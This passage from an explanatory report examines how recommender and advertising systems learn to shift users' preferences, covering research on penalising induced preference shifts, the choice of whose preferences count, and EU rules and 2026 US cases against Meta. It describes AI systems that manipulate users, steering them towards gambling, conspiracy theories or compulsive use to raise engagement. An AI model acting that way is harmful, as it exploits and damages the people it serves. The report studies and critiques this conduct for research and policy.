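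Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the simulated news site described earlier, where visitors become more interested in whatever they see. They selected among the competing networks as though visitors' interests had not responded to the site's choices. Interests then changed more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. But interests still changed, and even articles chosen at random caused some drift. Removing an incentive prevents harm only if the system's ordinary behaviour is harmless. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, which on this site is enough to change their interests.

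### Penalising changes in preferences

A company could instead predict how a policy will change its users and penalise changes it has no reason to trust. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes doing this before deploying the policy.

The method starts with records of what people saw and chose under earlier policies. A neural network uses a person's history to estimate their preferences at the next step. Nobody can observe those preferences, so the network learns by using its estimate to predict the person's next choice. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, which in the paper is that a person is more likely to pick an item the better it matches their preferences.

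The trained network can then simulate a policy that nobody has used yet. It estimates a person's preferences, the new policy picks the items to show, and the network predicts the person's choice. That choice becomes part of the history for the next step. After many repetitions with many simulated people, the designer can see how the policy would change those people's preferences.

To judge whether a change is worrying, Carroll and colleagues compare it with "safe shifts", meaning changes they have some reason to trust. One candidate is no change at all. The other is the way a person's preferences would develop if the items were chosen at random, which serves as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The distance between a policy's effect and a safe shift is

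*D* = Σ E[*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ − *x*ₜ · *u*ₜ(safe)],

summed over all steps *t*. Here *x*ₜ is the item the person chose, *u*ₜ their preferences under the policy, and *u*ₜ(safe) the preferences they would have had under the safe shift. The product *x* · *u* measures how well an item matches a set of preferences.

Suppose a policy gets a woman interested in betting. The offer she picks today is worth 0.9 by her present tastes but only 0.2 by the tastes she would have developed under random choices, so this step adds 0.7 to the distance. If she had picked running shoes, worth 0.6 by her present tastes and 0.5 by the others, the step would have added only 0.1.

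The penalised system maximises the sum of an item's value under the person's current tastes, their original tastes and the tastes they would have had under random choices. If the woman originally had no interest in betting, the betting offer scores 0.9 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.1. If the shoes were worth 0.6 to her at the start, they score 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.7, so the system would choose them. An ordinary system, which counts only her current tastes, would choose the betting offer.

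The researchers tested this on simulated users, with 10,000 past sequences of ten choices each. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably and were therefore easier to engage, so a planning system could increase engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The table gives average totals per user.

| Policy | Value by current tastes | By original tastes | By tastes under random choices | Sum |
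|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Reinforcement learning without the penalty produced the most engagement and drove most users towards the same tastes. Judged by users' original tastes, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. The sum for this policy was 35% lower than for the short-sighted policy, whose sum was 40% lower than for penalised reinforcement learning.

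The 35% gap is the more informative one because neither policy in that comparison had trained on the sum. The penalised policy had trained on exactly that sum, so its high score mostly shows that the training worked. The penalty also reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below the short-sighted policy's level and a loss few companies would accept voluntarily.

Those figures come from training and scoring with full access to the simulated users. A real company would have only its learned network. When the researchers trained the systems on that network instead, the penalised policy still had a much higher true sum, 15.52 compared with 3.36. But the network's estimate of the ordinary policy's sum was 7.17, more than twice the true figure. A company relying on the network would have ranked the two policies correctly but badly underestimated how far the ordinary policy had changed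 people.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they built their simulation so that a planner would act on its incentive to change preferences, and that real people's preferences are more complicated. In advertising, the "natural" development of someone's tastes under random ads also may not be a very trustworthy baseline, because a random draw from a platform's pool would include ads for casinos and scams.

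### Making the system short-sighted

A much simpler proposal is to train ad systems only on the immediate result. This weakens the incentive to influence a customer on Monday so that they buy more on Thursday, and the company needs no diagram or simulator. In the simulation above, the short-sighted policy produced 24% less engagement than the planner. It also moved users towards the same tastes, though much less strongly.

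Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain why no horizon is safe in every case. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one is worth +100. The system breaks even after two steps and gains from having changed him from the third step onwards. They prove that, in a simple model with one possible irreversible change, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile if it leads to a higher average reward than any policy that doesn't change the person.

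A short horizon removes slow plans of this kind, but it also leaves out slow harms, such as the loss of trust that clickbait causes. A system trained only on today's clicks would not have accounted for Google's reason for showing fewer ads. A company also cannot be sure that its system has a short horizon, since selection among competing versions can bring back the incentive to plan even with a discount factor of zero.

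### Whose preferences should judge the change?

All these remedies need some standard for deciding which changes are bad. If Bob's preferences change, he would object to what the system did under his old preferences but approve of it under his new ones. We can't decide which preferences to use from the numbers alone, because the same numbers can also describe influence that seems welcome, as when the system persuades Bob to take up running and he hates the first run but loves every one after it.

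Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts, and find a flaw in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making them easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any influence is fine if they end up approving of it |
| The person at the start | The system holds them to wants they might have outgrown |
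| The person they would have become without the system | The system can't help them do better than that, and harmful influence can still pay |
| The person at each moment, but the system must not alter how their preferences develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays |
| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
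| Every version they could become, all of whom must find the system at least as good as none | Often the only acceptable system is one that does nothing |

Reinforcement learning on clicks or purchases corresponds to the first row. A purchase counts as a success because the person wanted the product when they bought it, regardless of what they wanted before seeing the ads or will want next month.

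Following the person's original wishes can also turn out badly for them, even though it sounds safer. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one, he will be miserable and wish he hadn't. A system that followed his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him at it.

The case of RTM, the compulsive gambler who sued Sky Betting and Gaming, shows how much depends on whether a system follows a user's wishes at the time or his later ones. RTM wanted the company's offers in 2018, so a system guided by his wishes then would have kept sending them, while one guided by his wishes when he sued would have stopped. Most people would side with the later RTM because they believe compulsion distorted what he wanted earlier. That is a judgement about gambling, and it can't be found in a record of his clicks.

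In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) suggest distinguishing between changes to short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and basic values. By this scheme, an ad that makes someone want a different brand of shoe is less serious than one that makes a teenager ashamed of her body. They would limit how AI systems shape preferences and ask whether people endorse the changes on reflection. This is a framework for deciding what to regulate, and somebody must still decide when a person has reflected properly.

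### Measures that need no theory of the user

Companies can reduce some harms without settling whose preferences count, for example by asking people directly. Training on Meta's survey about Reels, described earlier, improved both ratings and engagement. For ads, companies could ask buyers a week later whether they regret the purchase. If a countdown offer brings 12 purchases per 100 people and buyers regret 5 of them, while a guide brings 10 and buyers regret 1, then counting only the purchases they don't regret gives 7 for the offer and 9 for the guide.

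Such a survey would have the limits described earlier, and its wording could greatly affect the answers. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when researchers described it by how many patients survived instead of how many died. A survey also records people's views after the ads may have changed them, so somebody whom the ads have turned into a keen gambler may report no regrets.

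To cap how often a person sees an ad, a platform only has to count the times it has shown it to them. If it stops after four reminders, someone who would give in at the fifth never sees it. The slot goes to the next-highest bidder, so the platform loses only the difference between the two prices. But caps on individual ads do little when many advertisers sell the same thing. Ten betting companies that may each show a person three ads a day can still show them 30 in total, so protecting that person would require a cap on all betting ads combined.

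Long-run holdout groups measure what weeks of ads do to people, including effects that nobody thought to model. Facebook's practice of withholding ads from 0.5% of users shows that this is feasible. If Meta had done the same across all its apps in the second quarter of 2026, it would have given up about $300 million, assuming those users would have brought in average revenue. Such a group would also be a better baseline for natural changes in preferences than random recommendations, because its members are real people who don't see the ads.

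A holdout can detect rare harms only if it is large and somebody measures the right outcome. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one user in 10,000 loses money to scam ads each year. A group of 15 million people who see ads would then include about 1,500 victims, easily enough to stand out against a group of the same size that sees none. But the losses appear in bank records, which the platform doesn't hold, and a company that compared only the two groups' time in the app could miss them.

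Outside audits can find problems that a company's own measures don't show. For example, Imana, Shen and colleagues bought ads, read the delivery reports, and found an extra cost in Meta's system for balancing the audiences of housing ads. To learn whether months of ads had changed what people want, an auditor would have to question users assigned at random to different policies and compare their answers, and only the platform can make those assignments.

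## What have courts and regulators required?

Suppose an advertising system shows a woman a countdown offer because similar people bought more in the week after seeing it. A law could restrict the data the system uses about her, ban targeting people like her, forbid what the offer does to her, or restrict the objective the system maximises. Most of the rules in force in the European Union and the United States restrict either the data or who can be targeted.

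### The data

The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, even if the user agrees. Profiling means using software to evaluate a person from their data, for example to predict what will interest them. Sensitive data include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation.

An advertiser therefore can't ask a platform to find people with diabetes. The ban is harder to apply to a model that processes thousands of past clicks. Suppose a man watches videos about insulin pumps and clicks on sugar-free recipes. The model can show him whatever sells well to people with that history, even though none of its inputs is labelled "diabetes". The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal a sensitive fact. But it is hard to tell whether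 a network with a trillion parameters has in effect inferred an illness.

The ban applies whether or not anyone meant to manipulate the man. But it covers only listed kinds of data. The list doesn't include a habit of buying in a hurry, which is the most useful data for choosing a countdown offer. It also doesn't include betting records unless they reveal a disorder, and Sky had profiled its compulsive gambler mainly from his transactions.

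### The person

The Digital Services Act also forbids platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. This ban, too, applies regardless of intent. It stops a system from singling out a child who can't resist a countdown clock, but the system can still learn that countdown offers for trainers sell well beside football videos and show one to every child who watches, because that requires no profile of any child.

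A platform also has to know which users are minors, and rules about data can make that harder. US law requires a website to get a parent's consent before it knowingly collects personal information from a child under 13. In a case about teenagers on Instagram and Facebook, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court concluded in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) that this law prevented it from ordering Meta to ask children for personal data, even to check their age. The court added that the law also makes it harder to train a model to recognise children under 13.

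### The effect

EU consumer law has long banned sellers from falsely claiming that an offer will end very soon in order to rush people into a decision. A countdown clock that restarts at zero is therefore illegal, whether a person or a system chose to show it. That specific ban doesn't cover a genuine deadline, even if a system targets the people most easily rushed by deadlines.

The EU's AI Act goes further. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if three other conditions are met:

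- the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision
- they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken
- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

A second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Like the first, it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require a manipulative technique.

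Both bans apply to systems that distort behaviour "with the objective, or the effect", so an unintended distortion can be enough. The first ban is harder to apply to unintended manipulation because it includes the word "purposefully", but the European Commission interprets that word broadly in its guidelines of February 2025. The Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or by exploiting the human feedback it trains on, without anyone having designed it to. On that reading, the ban could cover the chatbot that learned to encourage harmful habits in susceptible users. The guidelines aren't binding, however, and the Court of Justice may disagree.

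The AI Act is less strict about ordinary advertising. Its preamble says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. The guidelines likewise say that tailoring ads to people's preferences is not inherently manipulative. But a system would break the second ban, for example, if it aimed ads for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are desperate for money.

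The countdown offer would probably fall outside both bans. Suppose 12 in every 100 people who see it buy the shoes, and 10 would have bought them anyway. The offer led two people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, but nobody can tell which two. The first ban also refers to groups of people, so a randomised experiment might be enough to prove the effect. It is harder to show that buying a pair of shoes caused significant harm, although the preamble includes harm that builds up over time.

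Gambling losses can easily be significant. But the second ban would cover a compulsive gambler only if his compulsion counted as a disability or his finances as a particular economic situation. The first ban also concerns impaired decisions, so it may not cover user tampering. If months of ads turn someone into a keen gambler, each bet may be an informed decision by a person who now wants to bet.

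The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative interfaces, addictive design and personalisation that exploits people's weaknesses. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must approve any proposal, so the Act does not yet bind anyone. How well it addresses unintended manipulation will depend on whether the final text refers to a practice's purpose or its effect.

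### The objective

No EU rule specifies what a platform's ad system may maximise. The Digital Services Act comes closest. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year whether their services, including the way their systems select ads, pose serious risks, such as harm to users' physical and mental wellbeing. They must then reduce the risks they find, including unintended ones. But each platform makes its own assessment and chooses the remedy, so it could cap the number of betting ads and keep training its system to maximise purchases.

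American courts came closer to the objective itself in three cases against Meta in 2026.

| Case | Legal claims | Amount | Main changes | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, on teenagers | Misleading consumers (jury, March) and public nuisance (judge, August) | $375 million and $567 million | Fewer notifications, hidden like counts, a monthly time limit | Meta said it would appeal the August ruling |
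| 47 states, Washington, D.C. and three territories, on teenagers | Addictive design and misleading the public | $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion | A daily time limit, breaks in scrolling, an option to turn off personalised feeds | None expected, because Meta settled |
| New Mexico, on Facebook's promises | Misleading consumers | $25 billion | Not yet decided | Meta signalled in October that it would appeal |

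### New Mexico and the polluting factory

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading consumers about the risks of its platforms to teenagers. The jurors had to count the people under 18 who used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would not have used them if properly informed. They counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each.

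Judge Bryan Biedscheid then considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public. Such cases usually involve things like smoke or polluted water. Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order the owner to clean up but not to close. Biedscheid accepted the comparison. In his version, the platforms are the factory, ads and posts are its products, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children are the pollution.

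He made findings about engagement with posts, notifications and suggested accounts, but none about how Meta selects ads. However, the ranking systems he described work in much the same way as ad selection. In a 2023 presentation, Meta's researchers wrote that the ranking of posts for teenagers was "especially driven by engagement terms". According to an internal document from 2019, 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sex, were teenagers. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, even if the interest is little girls. A system can recommend children's accounts to a man by predicting which accounts he will engage with, without representing why he follows children.

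Judge Biedscheid found Meta liable under both New Mexico's nuisance statute and the older common-law nuisance claim. Neither required proof that Meta intended the harm. The statute requires that a company act knowingly, and the common-law claim doesn't require even that.

He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for treatment. For five years, Meta must also:

- stop most notifications to users under 18 at night and during school hours
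- hide like counts from them unless a parent agrees to show them
- limit them to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined
- never recommend their accounts to adults they aren't connected to
- regularly show users links to safety information

Biedscheid granted no relief on the design of Meta's algorithms, so the order doesn't change how the feed is ranked. He also didn't restrict autoplay or infinite scroll, though he agreed that these features contribute to addictive use. The order bans Meta from recommending teenagers' accounts to unconnected adults, but it doesn't change what Meta's systems maximise.

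One reason was that the state's requests about the algorithms were "vague and aspirational". Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, had testified that Meta could optimise for educational goals, ask users more often what they value, or measure value over a longer period. A judge can't easily check whether a company has given wellbeing enough weight. The settlement behind Meta's Variance Reduction System avoided this problem by setting numerical targets for who sees housing ads. A similar target for manipulation might limit the share of buyers who regret a purchase a week later, but someone would have to justify the limit.

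Biedscheid also worried about restricting one company while its competitors kept the same features. Meta had already threatened to leave New Mexico over the changes the state was seeking (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico*). After the ruling, Meta told ABC News that it disagreed and would appeal (*Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, 2026). Source NM reported that the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expected the appeal to take "months, if not years".

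### Is a ranking algorithm speech?

Free speech was another reason Biedscheid left the algorithms alone. Section 230, a federal law, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post there. Biedscheid held that it didn't block New Mexico's case, because the state was suing over Meta's own design choices. But he thought an order to change the ranking would probably violate both Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because it would directly alter how posts appear.

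These two defences are hard to combine. Biedscheid cited a 2024 ruling about a ten-year-old who died after TikTok recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to her. The federal appeals court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 doesn't protect. But the more a ranking counts as the company's own expression, the stronger the company's First Amendment claim. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), which challenges a California law on feeds for minors, describes the feeds as the work of employees who write content policies and design algorithms to curate posts.

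That argument seems weakest for a system that only maximises engagement. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated selecting posts according to a platform's own standards as protected expression. It left open whether that protection covers algorithms that respond only to how users behave. American courts also give commercial advertising less protection than other speech, and they give misleading advertising no protection. A rule about how platforms choose ads might therefore survive a challenge that would defeat a rule about posts, though none of these three cases tested a rule about ads.

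Platforms also argue that families can decide for themselves. Meta says it has introduced more than 30 tools to support teenagers and their families. Biedscheid agreed that parents have a role, and he let them change several default settings. But he found that Meta had made that role harder by failing to explain the risks clearly. Parents can limit a child's time on Instagram, but no setting shows them what the ranking system has learned about the child.

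### Proving that the objective did the harm

Meta disputed that its platforms had caused the harm. Its expert witnesses testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media damages mental health. Zachary Ward, a health science expert for the other side, analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico's students and estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they wouldn't have had without social media.

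Ward adjusted for other causes recorded in the survey. Such adjustments often failed in Facebook's advertising trials, even with thousands of facts about each user. Unhappy teenagers may also spend more time on their phones, which would make social media look more harmful than it is. Biedscheid found Ward's analysis reasonable and the approach of Meta's experts too restrictive. He also had other evidence, including testimony about experiments in which people who cut down on social media became less lonely and depressed. The conclusion that social media contributes to the harm is therefore better supported than the figure of one in ten.

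Even an exact figure wouldn't show how much harm came from maximising engagement. Ward's estimate covers all social media, and American teenagers are more likely to use YouTube or TikTok daily than Instagram. The estimate also includes things that would happen on any platform, such as bullying by classmates. Isolating the effect of the objective would require comparing Instagram with an otherwise identical version trained to maximise something else.

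The law didn't require that comparison. In New Mexico, a cause only has to be a significant link to the harm, and it can act together with other causes. Biedscheid could therefore hold Meta liable without deciding how much of the harm its ranking systems caused. He reduced the fund to reflect other companies' responsibility, using Meta's market share for several parts of the fund.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing apps that harmed young people. It awarded one plaintiff $6 million, and both companies said they would appeal. Negligence doesn't require intent, but each plaintiff has to prove that a company's negligence caused their injury.

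### What Meta agreed to change

Less than three weeks after Biedscheid's ruling, Meta settled with most of the other states. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) said the agreement resolved claims that Meta had designed Instagram with addictive features, knowingly exposed young users to serious mental harm and misled the public about safety. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large social media companies agree to comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). A federal judge approved the deal the day it was announced, as MLex reported in *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026).

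The settlement ended a trial in Oakland, California, in its second week, so no jury decided whether the claims were true, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing. But Meta agreed to some changes that Biedscheid had been unwilling to order. *Meta commits to make platforms less harmful, but questions remain over implementation* (Benjamin, 2026) lists a limit of two hours a day for teenagers, no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and an interruption after 15 minutes of continuous scrolling. Users will also be able to turn off personalised feeds. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies, but Benjamin notes that the auditor's powers and access to Meta's systems were still unclear.

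Most of these terms limit how long teenagers use the apps, and leave Meta free to maximise engagement during that time. If a girl cut her time on Instagram from three hours a day to two, Meta could still show her 120 ads a day by raising the rate from 40 an hour to 60. Turning off the personalised feed affects the ranking more directly, but only for people who do it, and the like-count setting described earlier suggests that few people change a default. None of the terms Benjamin lists deals with how Meta selects ads. Tom McBrien, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, said that more was needed to address the "abusive underlying data practices".

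### A $25 billion penalty for broken promises

The largest of the three outcomes came from a separate case that New Mexico brought over what Facebook told its users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech, and it had the least to do with ranking. The statements included Mark Zuckerberg's 2010 promise that Facebook would never sell users' information (Hendricks 2026, *Potential $219 billion penalty*). In September a jury found about 43.9 million violations of the Unfair Practices Act, the same law as in the March verdict.

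At $5,000 per violation, the penalty would have been almost $219.5 billion. In October Judge Francis Mathew reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 each. Mathew cited 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026). Facebook had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but it notified them about only two apps out of thousands. Mathew has yet to decide whether Meta must also change its practices, for example by accepting the independent monitor the state wants.

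Meta argued that the state had never shown that anyone in New Mexico saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them, and that such a large fine would be unconstitutional. Mathew imposed the penalty anyway. A claim that a company misled the public can therefore succeed without the evidence of harm that was so contested in the case about teenagers. But such a claim covers only what the company says, so Meta could avoid further violations of this kind by describing its use of data accurately while its ad system went on maximising conversions.
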